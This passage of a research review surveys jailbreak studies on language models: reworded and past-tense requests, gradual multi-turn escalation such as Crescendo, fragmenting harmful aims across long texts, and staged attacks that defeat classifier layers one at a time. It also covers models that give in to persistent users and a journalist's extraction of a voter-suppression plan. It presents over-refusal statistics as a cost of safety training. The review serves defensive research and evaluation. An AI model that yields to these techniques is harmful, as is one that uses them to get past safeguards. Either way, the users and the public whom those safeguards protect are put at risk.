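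The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples than the text it learns language from, so it may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered.

The past-tense results fit mismatched generalisation best, because training on past-tense examples removed the weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests, then tested it on 50 others. With enough of this training, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. The poetry results fit the same explanation, since few developers have probably trained their models to refuse harmful requests written in verse. But the weakness can also appear without an unusual style, since Addepalli and colleagues' questions were in ordinary prose.

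Requests that state a purpose look more like cases of competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives claims of an educational or research purpose as examples, because they strengthen the case for helping. JARGON uses the same pressure, since a model that refused to discuss safety research would be useless to safety researchers. The two failures can also occur together. Training on JARGON-style requests lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 66%, which suggests that unfamiliar wording explained only part of its success.

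Both accounts leave open whether a model fails to detect the danger or detects it and answers anyway, and there is evidence of each. *Friend or Foe* (2025) reports that models, when asked what the user was trying to do, described disguised harmful requests as harmless questions. In successful past-tense attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview, by contrast, the model often acknowledged in its reasoning summary that the request might be harmful, but answered because the question was about history.

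In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They took requests that had drawn unsafe answers, showed each model the request again without its answer, and asked whether it called for unrestricted help, limited help or a refusal. Some models often chose unrestricted help, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose limited help or a refusal, even though it had given an unsafe answer to the same request. Teaching such a model to recognise danger better would therefore fix only part of the problem.

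Hung and colleagues also studied how rewording affects Qwen3-8B's internal states, plotting the states for many requests so that similar ones appeared close together. JARGON's opening questions about research fell among the harmless requests. Its reworded harmful questions fell between the harmless and harmful groups, and those that drew the most harmful answers were closest to the region where the model refuses. Questions further from that region got through but drew less harmful answers. Attackers seem to face a trade-off, because the model refuses requests that are too plain and gives little useful information when they are too disguised.

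This picture comes from one small model, flattened to two dimensions, and it doesn't prove that a request's position causes the answer. Classifiers may have a similar grey zone. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) examined requests that a trained classifier rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. The original dataset labelled 70.1% of them adversarial, meaning that someone had written them to get past safeguards.

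### When new words should change the answer

Honest users also reword their requests. The restaurant's customer may mention an allergy only after the assistant refuses, and a good assistant should take that into account. Many requests are dual-use, meaning an answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the user's stated purpose is often the only clue to which it will serve. An ideal model would therefore change its answer when the purpose changes but not when only the phrasing does.

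Uppaal and colleagues built their test around this distinction. It contains 115 tasks, each written with a harmless purpose, an ambiguous one and a malicious one, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They gave these to 20 models and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers. On average, a model answered all five ambiguous versions safely for 53% of the tasks and all five unsafely for 21%. For 25%, it answered some versions safely and others unsafely.

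Some of those changes are probably due to chance. Uppaal and colleagues ran many of the models with their normal randomness, so five copies of the same text would sometimes have produced both safe and unsafe answers. Without a test of identical copies for comparison, the 25% is better read as an upper limit on the effect of phrasing. The distinction matters little to an attacker, because rewording a question and repeating it unchanged both give another chance of getting an unsafe answer.

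Clarifying the purpose of a request differs from rewording it, because it adds information. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, started with 398 requests that sounded harmful but came from users with harmless aims. In one case, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that they are taking a marketing course. Simulated users followed up in different ways over nearly 6,000 conversations with 14 models. Each request had a checklist of the harmless information the user needed. One AI model checked how much of it the answers supplied, and another scored the answers for harm.

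| Model | Needed information supplied: first reply | After clarification | Conversations with a harmful answer: first reply | After clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

The models supplied much more of the missing information when users explained their purpose than when they only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. The harmful answers are more troubling, because none of these users needed them. Longer conversations give a model more chances to produce harmful answers, but they can't be the whole cause, because harm scores rose less when users didn't explain themselves. Qwen3-Next seems to have become less cautious in general after an innocent explanation, while Claude Haiku 4.5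 mostly supplied what the user had asked for.

When users stated a purpose without repeating the request, the usefulness of the next answer rose by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 14.9 when they restated the request with the purpose built in. But stating the purpose alone increased harm by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, while restating the request increased it by 0.84. When a user repeats the request, the model may go back to answering the dangerous version of it.

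The users in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark always told the truth, so it measures how much believing honest users helps, but not the harm from believing users who lie. Attackers can copy an honest user's explanation, and real attackers do make false claims of permission. A model that learns to accept the marketing student's explanation will also accept it from a fraudster who types the same words, unless the model can use information outside the text to distinguish them.

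### What resists rewording

Some newer models resist older attacks well. To compare it with JARGON, Hung and colleagues tested a 2023 method in which an attacking model keeps refining a request until it works. The method succeeded on 5% of requests to GPT-5.2, 1% to Claude Opus 4.5 and none to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 68% to DeepSeek-V3.2. Researchers may put less effort into a rival method than into their own, but that would not explain such large differences between models.

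A model that resists one wording may not resist another. The two Claude models that blocked nearly all of the older single-message attacks answered every JARGON request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern in 2024. Attacks that added strings of odd characters worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o, while the past-tense attack worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers can evidently train against attacks they know about, so a low success rate for an old attack is weak evidence that a new one will fail.

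Such training also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. When refusals of past-tense requests made up 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's extra training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, but the share of refusals on a set of 100 harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the examples, the attack stopped working, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30% of the examples, it refused 61% of them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more training data would improve this trade-off.

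Hung and colleagues had a separate safeguard model read the conversation and advise the answering model on what to withhold. This lowered the JARGON attack's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%. The same advice made Llama 3 8B refuse everything, harmless or not. Training Llama on suitable answers avoided this but lowered the attack's success rate only from 83% to 74%.

Defences that look for strange text do badly against natural wording. Addepalli and colleagues tested three of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, including one that replaces words with synonyms and one that scrambles a few characters to see whether an attack stops working. The defences cut the success rate of a leading attack built from artificial text from 93% to between 4% and 11%, but they cut the success rate of the team's own natural questions only from 95% to between 82% and 88%. Filters based on meaning can also miss rewordings.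 OpenAI's input filter for the o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests in the past-tense study but only 27% of the past-tense versions.

Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that models should respond to an ambiguous request by turning it into a safer task and answering that in detail. The recipe assistant, for instance, could recommend a dish that suits the customer's allergy instead of hinting at what is in the sauce. The grader judged 19% of such answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 58% of answers that stayed general and left out the details, as developers have often told models to do. A general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are.

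The models chose which approach to take, which weakens this comparison. They may have offered a safer task mainly for requests where one was easy to find, and those requests may have been less dangerous to begin with. A proper test would make the same model answer the same requests with each approach.

### Whether the answers would help an attacker

An answer can count as a jailbreak and still be of little use. In the past-tense study, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fewer than half as many successes when Llama 3 70B judged the answers as when GPT-4 did. The gap can be wider when people are the judges. In *Self-HarmLLM*, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 75% when measured by searching for refusal phrases and 33% when judged by people.

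Reasoning models gave vaguer answers to the past-tense attack in 2024. GPT-4 judged that the attack worked on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the answers would be of little use to an attacker. Some explained in general terms how to write a harmful article without writing it, and others left out the detailed recipe. Across all models, the attack also worked best on requests for general knowledge, which an attacker could often find elsewhere, and it sometimes failed on very specific requests.

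*Beyond Context* (Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos, 2025) tested emotional appeals and academic justifications on versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Switching on reasoning made the answers more factually precise but did not make the models question the user's purpose. Claude Opus 4.1 was a partial exception and sometimes put the user's likely intent ahead of the information requested. These case studies show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

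JARGON's near-perfect scores should be interpreted with particular caution because its judge extracts the parts of a conversation that bear on the harmful request and scores only those. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove context and make an answer look more harmful than it was. For example, the extraction could leave out a warning that a method doesn't work.

AI judges can be wrong in either direction, and they are least accurate on ambiguous requests. When Uppaal and colleagues compared their AI judge with human raters on a harm scale from 0 to 3, it was off by an average of 0.17 points for harmless requests and 0.78 for ambiguous ones. The raters also disagreed with each other most about ambiguous requests, by 0.56 points. They were computer science students, who could tell whether an answer looked dangerous but not necessarily whether its chemistry was right. Checking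 the chemistry would take specialists who go through the instructions step by step.

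## Experiments with users who persist after a refusal

A user who can't edit the conversation record can still add to it by sending more messages. Each message gives the model another chance to answer, and the model's reply becomes part of what it reads next. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that a refusal left in the record makes another refusal more likely, while cooperative replies make further cooperation more likely. In most tests of longer conversations, models become more likely to comply as the user persists, though some recent models resist much better than others.

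### Gradual escalation

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described the best-known method, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The user begins with a harmless question on a related topic and approaches the forbidden request in small steps, building on the model's answers. The restaurant's customer might ask about the region's cooking, then about a spice the assistant mentioned, and only later about the red sauce. No single message looks alarming, so a filter that checks each one separately has little to flag.

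To automate the method, the researchers had GPT-4 play the user and judge the answers. They tried 50 harmful requests, each in ten conversations of up to ten rounds. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of conversations succeeded, and 98% of the requests succeeded at least once. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 100%. The best rival method on GPT-4, a many-shot attack, succeeded at least once on 86% of requests, but it sent only one message per try.

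*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks such attacks into their components, warns that a higher success rate may reflect only a larger search budget. Crescendo's results combine escalation with history editing, because when the target refused, the program deleted the refused question from the record and tried a different one.

The build-up seems to matter. In a small test that sought only a paragraph containing a swear word from Llama 2 70B, the estimated chance of compliance was 99.9% after the full build-up and 17.3% when the conversation skipped the first step.

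Defences that work on single messages can fail against a user who persists. For example, circuit breakers retrain a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. A range of unfamiliar single-message attacks had succeeded against this defence only 3.8% of the time on average. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated Crescendo conversations succeeded against it 54.2% of the time. The AI scorers didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers also carried out five attacks by hand. These confirmed that the attack can work, but the 54.2% figure remains uncertain.

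### The same questions for every model

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses user messages written in advance, because when an attacker adapts, it is hard to tell whether the model has weakened or the attacker has found better questions. In each of its 500 physician-reviewed scenarios, a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks about medication. Two follow-ups pursue the same aim in a different way, for example by asking about a typical dose. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the same three messages in each scenario, and each model's own replies stayed in the conversation record.

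Across all the models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, meaning they gave guidance the user could act on. The figure rose to 63.0% for second replies and fell to 53.1% for third replies. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. This share was lowest for Grok 4.3, at 24.4%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 96.2%. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and on a sample of 1,200 its labels matched the physicians' final verdicts 94.3% of the time.

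The messages were fixed, so the rise can't be due to a cleverer attacker, but the follow-ups may have been easier to answer. A question about a typical dose, for example, is a problem only because of the plan the user announced earlier. Some models may have responded to the newest question in isolation rather than given way under pressure. Sending the follow-ups without the first message would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model answered just as often, it was probably ignoring the plan.

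Models also give in to persistent users when the request is harmless. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes medical dialogues in which the model correctly declined to choose an answer and the user then kept suggesting wrong ones. Larger models were the best at defending a correct answer, but their performance fell the most when they had to defend a decision not to answer, with drops of 29.5 to 50 percentage points for three of them. Part of what looks like failed safety training may therefore be a general tendency to accommodate the user.

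### Fifty-one replies to one persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) followed conversations for much longer. They tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

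In the short version, the model wrote two replies to each message and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, until the conversation had branched into 2,048 paths. Salmani and Lewis repeated this ten times for each model and request. In the long version, they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. They count messages from both sides, so "depth 11" is the model's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st.

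| Model | Request | Safe first replies | Safe sixth replies | Safe 51st replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, no model went back to refusing, though some may have done so in individual conversations. The first-reply figures in the short version are each based on only 20 replies, but the later drops are far too large for the small sample to matter.

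Many tests count a conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful, which makes long conversations look worse even when the model's behaviour never changes. A model that gave a harmful answer 5% of the time, whatever came before, would fail at least once in 51 replies with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)^51 ≈ 93%.

Its 51st reply would still be harmful only 5% of the time. Salmani and Lewis report the share of safe replies at each point, so extra chances can't explain their result. Something about the conversation changed how the models answered, and a single-request test would have missed it.

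The user's latest message doesn't seem to fully explain why the model's replies became less safe. As the long conversations continued, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, and after 30 to 40 messages the share stayed near or above half much of the time. If only the latest message mattered, the model's replies should have become safer too, but they kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions were influencing later replies. They are cautious about this because a message as mild as "go on" can look safe and still continue a harmful request. The classifier may also be more likely to rate a reply as unsafe when the surrounding conversation looks harmful.

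The simulated user is another weak point. It makes thousands of long conversations affordable, but it was no more capable than the model it was talking to, and a person might have found better arguments or given up sooner. The study covered only two requests and no frontier model, and Salmani and Lewis describe it as a proof of concept. It doesn't establish how common the decline is.

### Commercial models

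Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, published a much broader comparison in May 2026. Its researchers Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-message attacks each and an average of 466 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. These are the success rates for seven of the configurations they tested:

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
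|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than in a single message. Extra turns should never lower the success rate, because an attacker can always open with whatever works in one message. The single-message and multi-turn tests must therefore have used different attacks, which could also explain some of the rise on the other models. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal. The table is good evidence that a low success rate for single messages doesn't guarantee a low rate in conversation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

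The two Grok rows are easier to compare because the model and the tests were the same. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Success depended far more on the model than on the attacker's tactic. The average success rate across all models ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, but for every tactic, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

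Conley and Chang chose to include difficult requests and relied on existing success labels without rechecking them. Conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so the share with at least one success was probably higher than the table shows. However, they tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds. In its summary of the report, Cisco concludes that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings are meant to inform its product, Cisco AI Defense. The conclusion may be right, but Cisco has a commercial interest in it.

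In other tests, some models usually stayed safe through long conversations. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools in simulated workplaces. An AI-driven user adapted to the agent's replies, and conversations averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out or enabled a forbidden action 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4%, compared with 47% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 58% for Mistral Large 3.

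The scoring also took into account what the agents did with their tools, which is firmer evidence than an AI judge's reading of a reply. Claude Opus 4.6 was safe partly because it was strict, with an over-refusal rate of 17% compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are preliminary. The forbidden actions were breaches of workplace policy, such as sending customer records to an outsider, so a model that kept refusing in these tests may not keep refusing a user who wants instructions for making a weapon.

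### Harmful aims scattered through a long text

In a long conversation, the harmful aim may never appear in any one message. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, isolated this problem by using single messages instead of conversations. They split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments that didn't reveal the aim on their own. They gave 15 models the fragments, either together or scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books, and ended each message with a neutral question. As a comparison, they hid the complete request in the same books.

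The models handled the complete request safely 100% of the time without the books and 95% of the time in the longest text, so length alone reduced safety only slightly when the request was explicit. With the fragments, the average was 55% without the books and 42% in the longest text. GPT-5.2 did best in the longest text, at 75% to 82% depending on how the fragments fitted together, while Gemini 3 Flash was safe only 2% to 14% of the time. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe, so some "safe" answers may still have given partial help.

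The models could connect the pieces. When Fu and colleagues split up harmless tasks in the same way, GPT-OSS-20B reassembled 95% to 100% of them. For harmful tasks, tested at the lowest effort setting and in a text of medium length, its written reasoning showed that it put the request together without recognising it as harmful in 72.7% of cases. In another 20.3%, it gave a warning and helped anyway.

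More reasoning helped a lot. In the longest text, the larger GPT-OSS-120B answered safely 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. This fits Cisco's result for Grok. But longer reasoning costs more to run, and over a third of the answers were unsafe even at high effort. Real attackers also split up their tasks, but over many messages, which gives the model chances to object that it didn't have in this test.

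### One journalist's conversation

The news site Transformer tried a far longer conversation with a human user. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, describes an exchange with Claude Opus 4.6 that ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. It began as alternative history, moved gradually to present-day American politics, and ended with an 11-page plan for a covert social media campaign to discourage people from voting in the 2026 midterm elections. An anonymous source had found the approach, and Transformer got a similar result from a separate account.

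The trial shows that a patient person could get a detailed harmful plan from a model that was still available to paying users in October 2026. The article doesn't count failed attempts, so we can't tell how often this works, and nobody tested whether the plan would have changed anyone's vote. One success isn't surprising, because SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco's attacks on this model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 3.6% of the time with a single message and 16.2% over several turns.

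Anthropic had simulated influence operations over several turns and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Transformer used different models and different tests, so its result doesn't contradict these figures. Even at 94%, an operator who made ten independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

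## Tests of complete safeguard systems against determined attackers

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model with few or no other safeguards. Commercial products often add classifiers, so an attacker has to get past those as well as the model. Companies, academics and government testers have attacked such systems and usually got through, taking anywhere from minutes to about 100 hours.

### A bounty for universal jailbreaks

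Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most requests in a forbidden area. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to someone with no training in chemistry, who would need help with many separate steps to make a weapon and couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system Anthropic built on this reasoning. The system is named after a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The list might allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model generated example conversations from the list. Anthropic translated and paraphrased them, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and used the results to train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

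Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with a checklist of technical details. Anthropic estimated from its logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got answers with similar detail to more than six.

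One reported attack seemed to succeed but turned out to exploit a bug. The classifier correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the software around it kept sending text to the user for up to 128 more tokens.

The 4,700 hours of human attacks targeted a prototype that put security first and refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained cheaper classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The study's best-known overhead figures come from these classifiers, which raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. With them, the system refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but that test was automated. The human attacks therefore provide little evidence of how secure the cheaper version was.

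Cunningham and colleagues later ran similar bounties against four designs, using eight questions. They called an attack a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
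| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 flaws in the oldest design let participants get answers to all eight questions, and participants took 27 hours on average to find them. The exchange classifier had one such flaw, which took 100 hours to find. Participants found no such flaws in the two newer designs. However, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A universal jailbreak may therefore exist even if nobody wins the bounty.

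Anthropic considers the last system ready for production. Its probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the system costs little to run. Participants attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover.

Having only one flaw could partly be luck. At the oldest design's rate of 0.0187 flaws per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would uncover about 3.7 on average. If flaws turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none would be

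e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

At the exchange classifier's rate, the same calculation gives about 48%. The bounty is therefore moderate evidence that the production system is harder to break than the oldest design, but almost none that it is harder to break than the exchange classifier. The questions, the payments and the models behind the classifiers also changed between tests. The reduction in computation is much more certain.

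Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that hid the request and disguised the reply on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. An attacker who can't check the chemistry would have trouble using answers that are wrong this often, but the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

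### Partial answers

Participants in the first bounty extracted some harmful information, even though nobody won. Under the later rules, an attack that fully answered five of the eight questions, or answered all eight with 40% of the detail, wouldn't count as a high-risk flaw. This threshold makes sense if the main worry is a novice who needs every step, but less sense if it is a chemist who is missing only one step.

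Dhahbi and Thimmaraju designed 13 techniques for evading four kinds of check, which look for suspicious words or harmful intent in either the request or the answer. They gave partial credit for partial leaks. Techniques that disguised suspicious words in the request scored 13%, while those aimed at the two checks on the answer scored 72% to 79%. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked least overall, at 42.8%, followed by GPT-5 at 55.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.5%.

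Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested commercial models from the outside, so they couldn't see which check had failed or whether a given check existed. The high scores may only mean that some techniques are good at getting past trained refusal. Their requests also came from general public collections, and many didn't involve the weapons that Anthropic's classifiers guard against. The result is still a good reason to publish how much each attack extracted, alongside the number of attacks that passed a threshold.

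### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

Developers often test a defence by running a list of published jailbreaks against it. If A is the list and S(a) the success rate of attack a, the test measures the average

(1/|A|) × Σ S(a).

An attacker, however, can pick the attack that works best, so what matters for security is

max S(a),

taken over every attack the attacker could find, including those not on the list. Suppose a defence completely blocks 99 of 100 known attacks and never blocks the last one. The test gives a success rate of 1%, but an attacker who discovers the last one succeeds every time.

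Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how large this gap can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Their programs generated attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to produce the next round. The researchers also ran an online competition with over 500 human attackers. They checked successful attacks by hand because automated judges can also be fooled.

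The adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original studies had mostly reported rates near zero. For example, the attack success rate against a model trained to ignore malicious instructions rose from 2% to 96%.

One of the 12 defences was circuit breakers, which had stopped nearly all unfamiliar single messages in one test but only about half of the Crescendo conversations in another. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against it. The tests differed in other ways too, but the first test alone would have made the defence look nearly secure.

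Four of the defences were filters that read text before or after the model. The automated attacks got past three of them over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Stacking several filters didn't solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters because they require few resources and stop unsophisticated attackers.

These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the 12 defences tested. Three of the four filters were small classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The attacking program also received each filter's confidence score after every try, which a commercial provider would have little reason to reveal. Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks by the user. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

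Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored how much computing power an attack would need. They gave their attackers plenty of it and tested only whether each defence would break. Their study therefore doesn't show how long a well-defended commercial system would resist attack.

On a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded every time. This doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the program, because hundreds of people have many more chances to find a weakness than one program has. But the result supports using bounties like Anthropic's, where participants can adapt to what they see.

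### Attacking one layer at a time

Layered safeguards are appealing because an attack has to pass all of them. Suppose a system has three independent layers, each of which lets through one attack in ten. An attack then gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

and an attacker who tries at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, they can solve the layers one by one and keep whatever already works. That takes about 10 + 10 + 10, or 30 attempts. A combination lock that clicks at each correct digit has the same weakness.

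McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested this idea on a system they built themselves, partly because they think a time-limited bounty could badly overestimate security. They put a request classifier and an answer classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model. For both classifiers they used Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model, which they showed a few examples of what to block. It did better than models trained specifically as safety filters. They let the system refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real product could, which gave the defence an advantage.

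The researchers used requests that had no plausible innocent purpose and counted only the most harmful answers as successes. The best existing attack they tried never succeeded, even with 40 tries per request. Their own staged attack, which defeated the layers separately and combined the results, succeeded on 71% of requests. This attack assumed that the attacker could see only the system's replies but could tell which layer had blocked a request.

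McKenzie and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic. Anthropic's service showed developers which layer had blocked a request to Claude Opus 4, and attackers could infer this for GPT-5. The researchers also found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking their parts separately.

In a harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't tell which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues developed an attack against a similar system of their own and then used it on the target, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This attack took 15 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, compared with 507 for the staged attack. It also sent the target far fewer suspicious requests, so a provider watching for repeated blocks would be less likely to notice. However, it wouldn't have worked on classifiers that read the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's do.

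The finished attack is a single message, so signing the conversation record wouldn't stop it. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer they come from, and running every request through every layer so that the response time doesn't reveal which one blocked it. They also suggest that providers keep their classifiers private and train them on private data, to make it harder for attackers to practise on a copy.

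Anthropic sends a reason code with a blocked request, and an attacker can use it to find out which layer to work on next. Hiding the source of a refusal has a drawback, though, because honest developers can use the code to explain the problem to a user or switch to another model.

### Whether a detector can judge context

A low overall refusal rate doesn't show that a classifier can let a toxicologist's question through while blocking a poisoner's, because most traffic has nothing to do with poisons. If one request in a thousand concerned dangerous biology or chemistry, a classifier could block half of those requests, legitimate or not, and still refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did, but they don't say how many more.

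Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form. One request in each pair asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analysing the program after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. He trained probes for five open models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, set each probe's cut-off to catch about 95% of the harmful ones, and then applied the probes to the pairs without changing them or their cut-offs.

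On ordinary requests, the probes scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one over 99% of the time. On the main set of 70 pairs, this fell to between 70% and 86%. At the original cut-offs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of 70 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe.

A standard test for over-refusal would have missed this. On 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the same probes blocked at most 1.2%.

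The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But the scores also depended on the topic, so no single cut-off worked well for all the pairs. Even when Schwarz chose new cut-offs using other pairs, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe, trained on the same ordinary requests, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

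Schwarz solved much of the problem with better training data. When he trained new probes on matched pairs, their average error on unseen pairs fell to between 4% and 11%. The "wall" in his title therefore seems to be mostly a limit of the usual training data. His probes were also simple, trained on only 200 examples each, and applied to small or mid-sized open models. Anthropic's training data includes harmless examples on sensitive subjects, so its probes may do better.

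The requests in this test were honest about what they asked for, and nobody had written them to fool a probe. Schwarz describes the harder problem with the expression

H = h(T, I, C),

where H is whether a request counts as harmful, T its text, I the user's intent and C the circumstances, such as whether the user has permission. A probe works from T alone, so it has to treat the marketing student and a fraudster who types the same words alike. More training can help a detector use what the text contains, but it can't supply facts that the text leaves out or lies about.

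#### Harmful passages in long inputs

Filters can also miss undisguised harmful text when enough harmless text surrounds it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages among harmless Wikipedia extracts and gave them to 15 filters, counting the strict and loose settings of the same filter separately. The filters caught an average of 76% of the harmful texts when inputs were about 250 words long, but 25% at about 32,000 words. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard fell from 84% to 69%.

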